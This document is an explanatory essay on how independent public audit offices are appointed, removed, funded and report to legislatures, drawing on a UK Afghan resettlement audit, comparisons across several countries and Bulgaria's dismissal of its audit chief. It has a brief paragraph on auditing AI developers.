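# Independent Audit Offices: Appointment, Removal and Reporting to the Legislature, from Public Spending to AI Developers

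## What a public audit office does and what makes it independent

A public audit office examines how other bodies keep their accounts, spend their money and do their work, and reports what it finds. Most countries have one top national audit office, which auditors call the supreme audit institution. Britain has the National Audit Office, the United States has the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and France has the Cour des comptes, or Court of Accounts. The ministries and agencies they examine are called auditees. The findings usually go to the legislature, which approves public spending and has few other ways of learning how the money was used.

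Most audit offices can read a ministry's records and publish their conclusions, but they cannot order the ministry to do anything. Their work is therefore useful only if readers believe that nobody pressured the auditor. This is why people have long argued over who should appoint the head of the office, who may dismiss that person, who funds the office, and who sees the report first.

### One audit from start to finish

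In February 2022 an official at the UK Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the ministry, believing that it held a limited set of data. The spreadsheet had 33,345 lines, with details of 18,700 people who had applied to move to Britain under schemes for Afghans who had worked for or with the British government. The ministry found out eighteen months later, when someone posted part of the data on Facebook. It went to the High Court, which on 1 September 2023 granted a super-injunction, an order that bans reporting of both the matter and the order itself. While the order was in force, the government set up a secret resettlement programme for the people it thought most at risk. The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) gives this account. The audit behind it went through all the usual stages, but one of them had already gone badly wrong.

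The head of the office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, decides what to examine. A Treasury guide, *Parliamentary scrutiny of public spending* (2015), places that decision at the start of the scrutiny cycle. In the Afghan case, the timing followed from a judge's decision to lift the super-injunction on 15 July 2025. The office promised two reports, the second of which became the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026). Staff normally scope an idea and discuss it with the body concerned before they begin fieldwork, as the National Audit Office's *NAO approach to investigations* (2018) describes. They limited the first Afghan report to what happened, how many people were involved and what it cost. The report does not judge whether the ministry managed the programme well, which is partly why the auditors could start in July and publish on 3 September.

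The auditors read the ministry's financial and management information and the papers of the Cabinet committee that had approved the programme. They could not find a separate record of the programme's costs because the ministry had mixed them in with its other Afghan spending. The ministry told the auditors that it had done so to comply with the super-injunction. It estimated that the programme would cost around £850 million, of which it thought the government had already spent about £400 million. It also estimated that 7,355 people were eligible and that resettling each person would cost £128,000. Multiplying those two figures gives about £940 million, but the auditors published them alongside the £850 million estimate without reconciling them. They did write that the ministry had not given them enough evidence to be confident that the estimates were complete and accurate.

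The ministry had withheld information from the auditor long before that. According to Parliament's press notice, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Afghan data breach*, the ministry had told only one audit director at the National Audit Office about a secret matter involving a data breach. It gave no numbers or likely cost and forbade the director to tell anyone else in the office. Beyond The Vote's *54th Report* (2025), which summarises the investigating legislators' findings, quotes their conclusion that the ministry could have informed the Comptroller and Auditor General in confidence and decided not to. As the Treasury understood the rules, they already covered this. In a letter of August 2025, also summarised by Beyond The Vote (2025), it took the position that the auditor must receive whatever the audit of the accounts requires, even where the public may not see it.

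Before publication, the office sends its draft to the auditee to check the facts. When the National Audit Office (2024) refused a request to release two such drafts, it said that agreeing the facts beforehand lets Parliament and the public debate the issues rather than the report's accuracy. However, a ministry that can correct facts may also try to negotiate the wording. One defence is to attribute claims openly. The Afghan report repeatedly uses "the MoD told us" for claims that rest on the ministry's word, including its explanation for the missing ledger.

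The finished report went to the House of Commons, as the National Audit Act 1983 provides, without going to the defence minister for approval. The Public Accounts Committee then examined it. Many parliaments have such a committee, which receives audit reports and questions officials about them. According to the committee's inquiry page, *Afghanistan Response Route (ARR)*, members questioned ministry officials on 8 September, five days after the report was published. The ministry's outgoing permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, told them that the period of secrecy had been "deeply uncomfortable" for him. In its report of 14 November, the committee asked for progress updates every six months and an agreement on how the ministry would inform the auditor if anything similar happened again.

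Follow-up is slower and more routine. The government answered the committee on 19 January 2026 in a document called a Treasury Minute, according to UK Parliament's *Afghanistan Response Route (ARR)* (2025). It also reports twice a year on its progress with the committee recommendations it has accepted. The auditors' second report, in March 2026, lowered the estimate of the number of people eligible from 7,355 to 4,926, mainly because the ministry had found that many of them qualified under an older scheme. In April the ministry wrote that around 4,000 people had arrived through the secret programme and that 68% of military personnel had completed their data protection training, as quoted in Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Defence* (2026).

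### Types of audit

Auditors usually distinguish three kinds of work. A financial audit checks whether an organisation's accounts are complete and accurate. A compliance audit checks whether officials raised and spent money within the law and the rules. A performance audit, which British auditors call a value-for-money study, assesses whether the spending was economical, efficient and effective.

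The same ministry can undergo all of these types of audit at once. The Ministry of Defence spent £52.7 billion in 2024-25, and the Comptroller and Auditor General qualified his opinion on its accounts for that year on two matters (National Audit Office, 2025). Qualifying an opinion means certifying the accounts with stated exceptions, and is part of financial audit. The Afghan report is harder to classify. The National Audit Office's *Defence and national security* lists it under "value for money", though the report says explicitly that it does not judge value.

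### An auditor for parliament, a court and a board

Countries set up these offices in different ways. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, and IDI, a body that supports audit offices around the world, describe the main models in *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026).

In the legislative model, the office exists mainly to help parliament hold the government to account. In the United Kingdom, the standard example, the Comptroller and Auditor General is an officer of the House of Commons, which means the auditor's legal duty is to the legislature and not to the government of the day. The auditor cannot punish anyone, so a finding has force only if a committee takes it up.

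France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes, is a court. In this jurisdictional model, the audit institution can hold individual officials personally liable for irregularities or losses in the public money they manage. A French reform that took effect in 2023 replaced several sets of liability rules with a single regime for serious financial misconduct. A litigation chamber of the Cour hears the cases, and appeals go to a new financial court of appeal. Because courts of accounts both audit and judge, they generally keep the two functions in separate parts of the organisation.

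Indonesia's audit office, the BPK, reports to the legislature much as the British office does, but a board makes the decisions that one person makes in Britain. A government that wants to influence a board has to win over more people. However, people whom OECD/IDI interviewed described parties dividing board seats by informal quota, especially when all the terms expire together. The European Court of Auditors, which has 27 members on six-year terms, avoids the worst of this because its founders gave the first members terms of different lengths.

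### Five ways to soften a report

The auditors wrote that the ministry had not given them enough evidence for its cost estimates. A government that wanted to remove or soften that sentence could have applied pressure at five points.

Appointment is the least visible way for a government to weaken an audit office's independence. A government that picks an auditor who would never criticize it has no need to interfere later. Even a well-qualified auditor can feel obligated to those who chose them. Several heads of audit offices told OECD/IDI that the people who appoint them may tacitly expect loyalty afterwards. Selecting the auditor in private, without published criteria, makes this obligation easier to create and harder for outsiders to see.

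An auditor who is near the end of a term and wants another has a reason to leave awkward findings for a later report. New Zealand addresses this by limiting its auditor-general to a single term of seven years. Britain moved to a single ten-year term in 2011. Before that, its auditor stayed until retirement, a rule that another country copied and still keeps, according to OECD/IDI.

If the law lets a government dismiss the auditor on a vague ground, such as a loss of confidence, a minister can put pressure on the auditor just by mentioning dismissal in conversation. Removal for cause reduces this risk by allowing dismissal only on grounds listed in law, typically misconduct or incapacity. It helps much less if the people who want the auditor gone also decide whether the misconduct took place.

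A government can also weaken an audit office through its budget, though this works more slowly. In a 2023 survey cited by OECD/IDI, 74% of audit offices had to submit their budgets through the finance ministry, which they also audit. The government can cut a budget without mentioning any particular audit. After a cut, an office that is legally required to certify accounts every year will probably protect that work and drop the investigations it chose to do. In the Afghan case, a smaller team might have run out of time to ask for better evidence and published the £850 million figure with a milder caveat.

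Finally, independence depends on the reporting line, the rule on who receives the findings, when, and whether anyone may delay or edit them. Delay can ruin a report even if nobody changes its text. OECD/IDI found that in some countries a finished report waits until someone with political interests chooses to put it before the legislature, which could easily be after an election. Canadian law removes that choice by requiring the Speaker to table the auditor general's reports on receipt, or within 15 sitting days if the House is not in session. Even strong systems allow small delays. Members of the US Congress who ask the GAO for an audit can hold back its publication for a limited time while they prepare.

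Most of this rests on testimony from 91 interviews that OECD/IDI conducted in seven countries and questionnaires it collected from 50 audit offices. This is good evidence of where auditors feel pressure, but much weaker evidence of how often they give way. OECD/IDI mainly argues that formal independence, which the law promises, can differ a good deal from actual independence, the freedom an auditor has in practice. The Afghan case supports this argument, because the ministry kept the programme from the British auditor for almost two years without needing to change the auditor's appointment, term, tenure, budget or reporting line.

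### From the act of 1866 to the Mexico Declaration

The modern British arrangement dates from the Exchequer and Audit Departments Act 1866. The Act created the post of Comptroller and Auditor General, which combined control over the release of public money with the audit of how departments had spent it, and required the audited accounts to go to the House of Commons. In the United States, the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 moved federal auditing from the Treasury to a new General Accounting Office, independent of the executive departments. Congress renamed it the Government Accountability Office in 2004.

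International standards came later, when the auditors' own world association, INTOSAI, adopted the Lima Declaration in 1977. Its 25 sections, reprinted in INTOSAI's *Declarations of Lima and Mexico*, call for audit offices that have a basis in the constitution, have access to all financial records, choose their own programme of work and publish a report every year. The declaration also states that because an audit office is part of the state, it cannot be absolutely independent of it.

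Thirty years later, INTOSAI's congress in Mexico City turned these ideas into eight principles. We inferred the dangers in the right-hand column from the provisions that accompany each principle.

| Principle of the Mexico Declaration (2007) | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. An effective legal framework that officials apply in practice | Independence that rests on custom, or exists only on paper |
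| 2. Independent heads and members, with security of tenure and legal immunity for their official acts | Dismissal or prosecution in revenge for a report |
| 3. A broad mandate and full discretion in using it | Governments steering auditors away from sensitive subjects, or placing spending beyond their reach |
| 4. Unrestricted access to information | Auditees choosing what the auditor sees |
| 5. The right and the duty to report | Gag orders, and auditors who prefer silence |
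| 6. Freedom to decide the content and timing of reports, and to publish them | Political editing, and delay until a finding no longer matters |
| 7. Effective follow-up of recommendations | Auditees waiting for public attention to move on |
| 8. Financial and administrative autonomy, with adequate resources | Governments starving the office of money or staff |

Four of the five controls fall under principles 2 and 8. The fifth, the reporting line, falls under principles 5 and 6. Principle 4 covers the problem in the Afghan case.

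The preamble to INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007) acknowledges that no audit office met all of the declaration's detailed provisions. According to the document's revision history, the main changes since then are an amended preamble in 2018 and editorial changes in 2019. The declaration requires the process for appointing and removing the head of an audit office to ensure independence from the executive, but does not mention independence from the legislature in that provision. Elsewhere, it rules out interference by either branch in the choice and conduct of audits.

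In December 2011 the UN General Assembly recognised, in Resolution 66/209, that audit offices can do their work only if they are independent of the bodies they audit. It encouraged states to apply both declarations in ways consistent with their own institutions. The Assembly adopted a second resolution, 69/228, in 2014, but neither resolution is binding on governments.

### When the auditee is an AI developer

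All of these rules are designed for bodies that spend public money. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, gets most of its money from investors and customers, and no minister answers to parliament for what it does. The Lima Declaration provides for audits of private firms only where the state holds a substantial stake, dominates the firm or subsidises it. An auditor of an AI developer would mainly examine a technology and the harm it might do, including kinds of harm that have not yet happened, rather than trace past spending.

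## The case for an auditor chosen by and answerable to the legislature

The rules of public audit, and the main argument for tying the auditor to the legislature, developed around public money. Legislators approve the spending, but nearly everything they later learn about how a ministry used the money comes from that ministry, which has an incentive to make itself look good. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) gives a job to another (the agent), who then knows far more about how the job is going.

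A common remedy is to hire a second agent to check on the first. A house buyer, for example, hires a surveyor. If the seller had picked the surveyor, paid the fee and could cancel the visit, the survey might still be accurate, but a sensible buyer would not rely on it. Cullen (2017), in *Independent Officers of Parliament*, traces the idea of an officer of Parliament back to Westminster and gives a similar explanation, that parliaments create these officers to improve their own oversight.

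Someone has to appoint the auditor, set the budget, and be able to dismiss the rare auditor who turns out to be corrupt or incapable. If the government holds these powers, it controls its own audit. Judges could hold them instead, or auditors could choose their own successors, but neither group approves public spending or answers to the public for it. Legislators do both. Auditors also need the backing of a body with powers of compulsion because they cannot give orders themselves, and legislators can summon officials and refuse next year's funds.

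In some countries, the audit office still answers to the government it audits. The National Audit Office's *Making SAI independence a reality* (2015), written for auditors across the Commonwealth, described audit offices that were departments of the finance ministry, with budgets approved by the governments they audited and heads who could lose their jobs without proper process. It warned that finance ministries may argue that such an office is already independent enough, and may see direct funding from parliament as a threat to their role as guardians of public funds. The first argument is hard to take seriously when the ministry employs the people who audit it. The concern about funding is more reasonable, because an audit office that set its own budget would spend public money unchecked, a problem British law addresses.

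### The British statutes

Two statutes set out the British arrangement. The *National Audit Act 1983* made the Comptroller and Auditor General an officer of the House of Commons. A backbencher introduced it as a private member's bill, and it had wide all-party support, according to the National Audit Office's *The early years*. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* later replaced the 1983 act's clauses on the auditor's appointment and status.

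The monarch formally appoints the auditor at the request of the House of Commons. Only the Prime Minister may move the motion for that request, and only with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee. The 1983 Act already contained both conditions. They give the Prime Minister and the chair a veto each, but the chair, who must come from the opposition under the House's own rules, cannot propose a rival candidate, and the Commons votes on one name. Describing the British auditor as "chosen by the legislature" is therefore a slight overstatement.

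If the two sides cannot agree, the National Audit Office may, with the consent of a parliamentary commission, authorise one of its employees to carry out the auditor's functions for up to six months. The deadline gives both sides a reason to settle, though perhaps a weaker one for the government, which can probably tolerate a gap in auditing more easily than the opposition can.

Before the auditor's single ten-year term begins, the Prime Minister and the committee chair jointly set the salary, no part of which may depend on performance. It is paid from the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, under standing legal authority, so an annoyed majority cannot cut it in an annual vote. An auditor who cannot be reappointed might still hope for a government job afterwards, so the 2011 Act also restricts what former auditors may do. For two years after leaving, they may not take a post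 in the gift of the Crown or work for any body that the office audits, except as the auditor general for Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

The Act allows the monarch to remove the auditor at the request of both Houses of Parliament, without requiring cause. It does list grounds for dismissing most of the part-time members of the National Audit Office's board, including misconduct, bankruptcy and three months' absence from meetings. The auditor's only protection is that both Houses must agree. A government with a Commons majority could expect to win the vote there, but it would also have to win in the House of Lords, whose members do not owe their seats to the last election.

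The National Audit Office's budget goes through the Public Accounts Commission, which is separate from the Public Accounts Committee. The Commission has nine members, all MPs: the committee's chair, the Leader of the House (the minister who manages the government's business in the Commons) and seven others, none of whom may be a minister. Each year the auditor and the office's board draw up an estimate of what the office needs. The Commission reviews the estimate, may change it, and lays it before the Commons. It must consider the Treasury's advice but may reject it.

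This arrangement addresses the finance ministries' worry about money. Somebody outside the audit office still examines its spending, and the Treasury can still argue that the estimate is too high, though it does not make the decision. The National Audit Office's 2015 guide recommended the same design to other Commonwealth countries, with a commission that would consult the finance ministry without being bound by its advice.

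The auditor's last protection is control over the work. The 2011 Act gives the auditor "complete discretion" in carrying out the job, including whether and how to conduct a value-for-money examination. In practice, according to the National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016), the auditor also decides when to carry out these examinations and how many to do. The 1983 Act gives the auditor a right of access to the examined body's documents and the power to report the results to the Commons.

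Spending limits constrain that discretion, however. The auditor and the board must agree a strategy that caps the auditor's spending each year, and the Commission can modify the strategy before approving it. Its members cannot stop an audit of, say, a submarine programme, but by keeping the cap low for several years they could leave the office too small to do that audit well.

### New Zealand, Canada, Australia and Paraguay

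Three other countries with parliaments on the British model have written the same ideas into law, with differences that matter.

| | Appointment | Term | Removal | Budget | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Prime Minister proposes, the opposition chair of the Public Accounts Committee agrees, the Commons votes | 10 years, once | Both Houses, no grounds listed | A commission of nine MPs reviews it and may change it | May report examinations to the Commons |
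| New Zealand | Governor-General appoints on the recommendation of the House | Up to 7 years, once | Protections modelled on those of senior judges | The House recommends it, with advice from a committee that the Speaker chairs | Must report to the House at least once a year, and may report to anyone |
| Canada | Government consults the party leaders, then both Houses vote | 10 years, once | Both Houses, for cause | Government proposes it, Parliament votes it | Speaker must table reports on receipt, or within 15 sitting days if the House is not sitting |
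| Australia | Minister proposes, a joint parliamentary committee approves | 10 years, once | Both Houses, for misbehaviour or incapacity | Government proposes it, and the joint committee may ask for the draft | Reports go to both Houses |

New Zealand adopted this model only in 2001. Until then, the Crown appointed the auditor. *A New Age for Public Auditing*, by Buchanan and Simpkins, two senior officials of the audit office, explained that the auditor and deputy would join the Ombudsmen and the environment commissioner in a small group appointed on the House's recommendation and accountable directly to it. The *Public Audit Act 2001* also handles vacancies better than British law does. The deputy is also an officer of Parliament, appointed in the same way, and holds all the auditor's powers during a vacancy, so a government would gain very little by delaying the choice of a successor.

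Sources differ slightly on the Auditor-General's term. The Office of the Auditor-General's guide for new MPs (2017) describes a non-renewable seven-year term, whereas Horowhenua District Council's summary of the law, *Office of the Auditor General*, gives a single term of no more than seven years. The New Zealand Gazette's *Appointment of Controller and Auditor-General* (2025) records that the present holder, Grant Taylor, was appointed for the full seven years from 3 July 2025. A maximum is still a weaker safeguard than a fixed term, because a government and House could offer only two years, and the appointee would soon need another job.

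In Australia, the weak point is the search. The joint committee must approve the minister's candidate, but when the post came up, a recruitment firm invited applications on behalf of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as stated in Hudson's advertisement, *Career Defining, National Leadership Opportunity*. That department is one of the bodies the auditor examines. A committee that sees only the final candidate can reject a bad one, but it will probably never hear of an excellent but awkward applicant who was rejected in the first round. The British chair has much the same problem, since only the Prime Minister can propose a candidate.

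The Canadian and Australian governments also keep more control of the audit office's budget. Australia's *Auditor-General Act 1997* (2018 compilation) lets the joint committee request the office's draft estimates and protects the money once Parliament has approved it. These provisions help, but the government being audited still writes the first draft of the budget.

Paraguay has gone further than any of the four in opening up the appointment. The Senate publicly proposes a shortlist of candidates who meet criteria set out in advance, and the Chamber of Deputies elects one by absolute majority. The president has no formal part in either stage. The OECD's *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions*, a chapter of the OECD/IDI study, describes recorded votes in open session, live coverage on the congressional television channel, and public information about each candidate's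 qualifications. The OECD thinks this process gives a new auditor an initial "bonus of credibility", which the auditor can lose through later conduct.

Openness is valuable because it makes choosing an unqualified friend embarrassing, but a party that controls both chambers can still write the shortlist and win the vote. Journalists can check a recorded vote, but so can party leaders, who can see which of their members disobeyed.

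### An officer who takes no orders

Although the auditor is called an "Officer of Parliament", Parliament cannot tell the auditor what to do. An ordinary employer both decides who has a job and instructs that person, but the statutes separate these powers and give Parliament only the first. If Parliament also held the second, a majority could direct audits at its opponents and away from its friends, and the auditor would take orders from the legislature instead of the executive.

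Australian law is the most explicit that an auditor can be an officer of the legislature without being under its direction. Section 8 of the Auditor-General Act makes the auditor "an independent officer of the Parliament" but limits Parliament's powers over the auditor to those given by legislation. "Parliament" here includes each House, every committee and every member. Nobody may direct the auditor on whether to conduct a particular audit, how to conduct it, or how much priority to give it. The drafters seem to have anticipated and ruled out the argument that an officer of Parliament must obey Parliament.

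British law has a similar effect in fewer words. The 2011 Act gives the auditor complete discretion and an exemption from the employment rules that cover House of Commons staff. New Zealand law makes independence a duty. The auditor "must act independently", so an auditor who did whatever a committee asked would be breaking the law, even if nobody had applied any pressure.

Legislators still have a say in what is audited. The British auditor must have regard to proposals from the Public Accounts Committee, and the Australian auditor must have regard to Parliament's audit priorities, as determined by the joint committee. If the British committee proposes an audit of hospital building, the auditor must consider the proposal properly but may decline it and look at prisons instead. The law protects that decision, but declining may still have consequences, because the committee's chair also sits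 on the Commission that reviews the auditor's budget.

The British office also has a board, another body that might try to steer the auditor. Draft clauses in the Public Accounts Commission's *Sixteenth Report*, which preceded the 2011 Act, would have required the auditor to take the board's strategy into account. Under the Act as passed, the auditor and the board prepare the strategy jointly, but the auditor must still have regard to any advice the board offers. The National Audit Office's *Governance of the NAO* describes the result as a modernised office in which the auditor remains independent "in matters of audit judgement".

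In exchange for this freedom, the auditor stays out of policy. The 1983 Act does not entitle the British auditor to question the merits of a department's policy objectives. Where a government policy binds a New Zealand public body, the auditor may examine only how efficiently and effectively the body worked within that policy. The committees that receive the reports mostly observe the same limit. Canada's public accounts committee generally concentrates on administration rather than policy, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*.

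Under this rule, the British auditors of the Afghan resettlement programme could report what it would cost and how weak the evidence for that figure was, but not whether Britain should have admitted more or fewer people. The restriction makes sense in a system that depends on the consent of rival parties. An auditor who took sides on policy would look like another politician, and the government would then have a respectable reason for wanting to control the appointment. The drawback is that some of the worst waste comes from policies that were bad ideas from the start, and the auditor can do little more than report what those policies cost.

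### When the governing party controls the legislature

One objection is that, in a parliamentary system, the government usually holds office because it has a majority in the legislature, so ministers may regain through their own party the powers that the law gives to the legislature. The OECD notes that the executive may use its majority to influence the appointment even where legislators make the final decision. If party discipline is tight enough, the Prime Minister chooses the auditor and the parliamentary vote is a formality.

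Defenders of the British model usually answer that the opposition chairs the Public Accounts Committee. Only MPs from the official opposition may stand for chair, under a standing order whose text UK Parliament traces to 4 March 2010. Canada has an equivalent rule, which the clerk read out before the committee elected its chair, as recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #1 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. British law also requires the chair's agreement to appoint the auditor, so even a government with a large majority needs the consent of an opposition MP.

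This is a good reply, but it has two weaknesses. First, the veto is in an Act of Parliament, but the rule about the chair's party is only in the standing orders of the House of Commons, which a majority of the House can change. The Act refers only to "the person who chairs the Committee of Public Accounts", so a determined government could drop the standing order, install one of its own members as chair, and satisfy the Act by getting that member's agreement. Second, even under the current rule, MPs from the governing party vote in the election for the chair, so they help to decide which opponent will hold the veto.

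The auditor's budget has less protection than the appointment. The House appoints seven of the nine members of the Public Accounts Commission from among its MPs. They cannot be ministers, but the 1983 Act does not require a balance between parties, so it would let a government fill those seats with loyal backbenchers.

An opposition chair can also set back the auditor's independence by seeming partisan. The National Audit Office warned in its 2015 guide that governments are more likely to resist giving the auditor greater autonomy if they see the opposition using the committee as a political weapon. The chair is supposed to represent the opposition when the auditor is appointed and act almost neutrally afterwards, which some people can manage.

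A broader reply is to require consent across the parties. The OECD suggests requiring a supermajority, such as two-thirds. Britain does not require one and relies on the single chair. Canadian law requires the government to consult every recognised party leader, which is much easier than winning their agreement.

Cross-party consent should work when politicians do not know who will govern next, because a party that expects to be in opposition within a few years has a selfish reason to want an auditor who is hard on whoever is in power. Where elections are uncompetitive and one party expects to keep winning, that party has no such reason, and it may well hold two-thirds of the seats. These places most need a tough auditor. Parties that alternate in power can also make cross-party consent a weaker check by trading posts. Several parties had consented to the informal audit board quotas that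 people described to OECD/IDI, and the quotas still produced members who owed their seats to a party.

Long terms are the remaining defence. A British parliament lasts at most five years and a New Zealand one three, so auditors with single terms of ten and seven years respectively will normally still be in office after the members who approved them have left or at least faced re-election. The OECD adds that the term should not coincide with the electoral cycle, so that winning an election does not also bring the choice of auditor. These arrangements reduce the auditor's debt to any particular majority, but they do much less where the same party wins three elections in a row and then appoints the successor too.

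Statutes cannot close all of these gaps, and the British system clearly relies on custom. Erskine May's *Committee of Public Accounts (Public Accounts Committee)*, from the standard guide to British parliamentary procedure, records that a Treasury minister is by convention a member of the committee, receives the agendas, and does not attend the meetings. That arrangement would not survive a government that had stopped caring about it. Audit offices themselves seem to agree that informal support matters. Of the main factors they named to OECD/IDI as strengthening their independence, 58% were informal.

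Security of tenure also protects a weak auditor, and better drafting would make this problem worse. If a governing party installs someone pliable, the ten-year term, the guaranteed salary and the need for a vote of both Houses to remove them will shield that person from the next government, which might have wanted someone braver. Making removal easier would not solve the problem, since some parliaments have dismissed auditors for being too brave. Stronger tenure therefore makes the initial choice more important, and a Prime Minister and one opposition MP settle that choice in a few weeks.

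## The case for keeping the auditor at a distance from the legislature too

Legislators also have reasons to dislike an honest audit. Members of the governing party share the blame when a ministry wastes money, and members of the opposition may have run the same ministry a few years earlier. In Hungary the audit office also checks the finances and campaign spending of political parties, so the MPs who elect its president belong to parties that the president's staff examine. The argument against letting a finance ministry choose its own auditor seems to apply to these parties too.

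Aktan and İnce (2025), in *Yüksek Denetim Kurumlarının Bağımsızlığı ve Tarafsızlığı*, ask whether auditors can decide fairly and impartially when politicians in power have chosen them. They want countries to rethink how they elect and appoint the heads of audit offices, and they list both parliament and the executive among the bodies that auditors need protection from. İnce is himself an auditor at Turkey's court of accounts.

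The tacit loyalty that heads of audit offices described to OECD/IDI can be to a party group in parliament as easily as to a minister. Interviewees broadly agreed that the chance of a second term makes the problem worse. Even an auditor who ignores that incentive will lose some public trust if voters suspect otherwise. Party leaders can also arrange party quotas on audit boards among themselves, without any interference from the government.

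These interviews do not show how often the pressure comes from legislators, and in the 2023 survey of 166 audit offices that OECD/IDI cite, the growing concern was interference by the executive. But the case for distance holds even if legislators are no worse than ministers, as long as they belong to the same parties.

### Supermajorities in a chamber of 100

A supermajority rule forces the largest party to find allies unless it already has enough seats to meet the threshold. Suppose a chamber has 100 seats, every member votes, and the same threshold applies to appointing and removing an auditor. A simple majority is 51 votes, two-thirds is 67 and three-quarters is 75.

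| Seats of the largest party | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Appoints or removes alone | Needs 12 more votes | Needs 20 more votes |
| 67 | Appoints or removes alone | Appoints or removes alone | Needs 8 more votes |
| 76 | Appoints or removes alone | Appoints or removes alone | Appoints or removes alone |

In a 100-seat legislature, a two-thirds rule prevents a party with 55 seats from appointing the auditor on its own, but not a party with 67. A three-quarters rule would stop both, but it would also let any 26 members block an appointment, compared with 34 under the two-thirds rule.

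When the rule covers removals, it also lets a party protect its own appointee after losing power. Suppose a party with 67 seats appoints a loyal auditor and then falls to 34 seats at the next election. It can no longer choose an auditor alone, but it can still keep the present one, because the other parties together have only 66 votes. If it loses one more seat, its opponents can remove the auditor, but only if they all agree.

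The exact wording of the two-thirds rule matters a lot. If the law requires two-thirds of the votes cast, rather than two-thirds of all members, the 55-seat party can win alone whenever 18 of its opponents stay away, since 55 is just over two-thirds of the remaining 82 votes. An opposition that walked out in protest would let that party fill the post without its agreement.

A high threshold can cause deadlock. If the other parties refuse the 12 votes that the 55-seat party needs, the outcome depends on the rules for vacancies. If the government may name an acting head, it can keep a compliant one in place for years by proposing candidates the other parties are sure to reject. If the outgoing auditor stays until a successor is appointed, whichever side likes the outgoing auditor has no reason to settle. A law could lower the threshold to a simple majority after several failed votes, but then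 the 55-seat party would only have to wait through those votes to appoint its own candidate.

While the auditor's post is vacant, an acting head whose job could end next week will probably not start a three-year examination of defence procurement. The least bad default may be to have the post filled temporarily by a deputy whom legislators have already approved under the same rule as the auditor, which is close to what New Zealand does.

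### Split appointments, single terms and boards

A country can also weaken an auditor's tie to any one patron by having one body nominate candidates and another elect the auditor, as Paraguay's two chambers do. The nominating body cannot be sure which of its candidates will win, and the electing body cannot reward a friend who is not on the list. The auditor still owes something to both bodies, but may be less beholden to each than to a single appointing body.

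The split achieves little when one party controls both bodies, as the 67-seat party would if it also had a majority on a nominating committee. The shortlist also has to offer a real choice, because a nominating body that puts forward one ally and two people nobody could vote for has in effect made the appointment itself.

A single non-renewable term, like New Zealand's, means the auditor can't hope for reappointment, though they may still feel grateful to those who appointed them. OECD/IDI found that a short or flexible term can undo this benefit by creating expectations of early replacement or political bargaining.

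A country can stagger appointments to a board. In a country that votes every three years, for example, a board might have nine members serving single nine-year terms. If all nine terms end together, whoever governs then fills the entire board. If three terms end after each election, a party fills three seats with each victory, so it must win two elections in a row to fill a majority and three to fill the board. The European Court of Auditors staggers its terms and also lets each member state propose only one member.

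Between appointments, how much protection a board gives depends on its voting rules. If all nine members had equal votes, a government would have to win over five of them, but people told OECD/IDI about politically appointed members whose voting rights were undefined or unbalanced. Readers of a softened report will also find it hard to work out which members softened it.

### Judicial status and removal by a court

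Members of France's Cour des comptes have the protections of judges. According to Aktan and İnce, many developed countries without such a court give the leaders of their audit offices a legal status similar to that of senior judges. These protections are meant to keep people from losing such posts for reaching unwelcome conclusions.

Judicial status helps mainly after the appointment, because somebody still has to choose the judges. The French president appoints the head of the Cour des comptes by a decree adopted in the council of ministers. The French model therefore leaves the auditor well separated from the legislature but less separated from the government at the time of appointment.

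There is also little sign that making the auditor a court leads to cleaner government. Blume and Voigt compared about 40 countries in a 2011 article that Aktan and İnce summarise. They found that an audit office's independence, mandate and organisation had no clear effect on fiscal policy, government effectiveness or productivity. The one exception was perceived corruption, which was significantly higher where the audit office followed the court model. This is a correlation in a small sample, and many countries inherited their courts of accounts along with the rest of a French, Spanish or Portuguese legal system, so the finding doesn't show that the courts are to blame.

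A country can borrow a narrower protection from the judiciary by letting only a court dismiss the auditor. Politicians who want to remove the auditor must then bring a charge, produce evidence and persuade people outside the legislature. In a weaker version, politicians act first and the auditor can challenge them in court afterwards. In the 2023 survey, only 43% of audit offices could appeal against interference to a supreme court or its equivalent, up from 39% three years earlier.

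### Bulgaria: a unanimous court, months later

Bulgaria's parliament elected Tsvetan Tsvetkov as president of the National Audit Office in March 2015 by 146 votes to 1, with 21 abstentions. He was the only candidate left, according to *Tsvetan Tsvetkov Elected National Audit Office Head*, a report by the national news agency, BTA. A smaller party had withdrawn its nominee, Goritsa Grancharova-Kozhareva, and its leader explained that the office should have the broadest possible support in parliament.

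On 20 January 2023 a later parliament voted 118 to 82 to remove him, according to BTA's *National Assembly Removes Audit Office Head Tzvetan Tzvetkov*. The leaders of four party groups had proposed the removal, including the leader of GERB's alliance. GERB had helped nominate him in 2015. Parliament made Grancharova-Kozhareva, by then the office's vice-president, acting head.

The National Assembly cited two articles of the constitution and one of the audit act as the legal basis for dismissing Tsvetkov, according to the Bulgarian National Audit Office's *The 48th National Assembly released the President of the National Audit Office*. On national television, Tsvetkov blamed his dismissal on his office's critical reports and called the reasoning behind it an artificially fabricated scandal, as quoted in BTA's *Former Audit Office President*.

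MPs from the alliance of Continue the Change and Democratic Bulgaria challenged the removal in the Constitutional Court, which unanimously declared it unconstitutional, according to BTA's *Removal of National Audit Office Chair Tzvetkov Declared Unconstitutional*. On 7 July 2023 parliament passed a further decision to deal with the consequences, and that too went to court. The Constitutional Court reasoned that Tsvetkov had legally remained president after 20 January, and described the election of an acting president as a duplicate.

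Tsvetkov was elected almost unanimously, but parliament could remove him with far fewer votes. The 118 votes for his dismissal were fewer than half of the 240 seats. A rule requiring two-thirds for removal would have stopped the dismissal that day, whereas the court took months to act, and somebody else ran the office in the meantime. Legislators who want to protect an auditor should probably worry at least as much about the threshold for removal as about the one for appointment.

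### Hungary: a two-thirds majority changes hands

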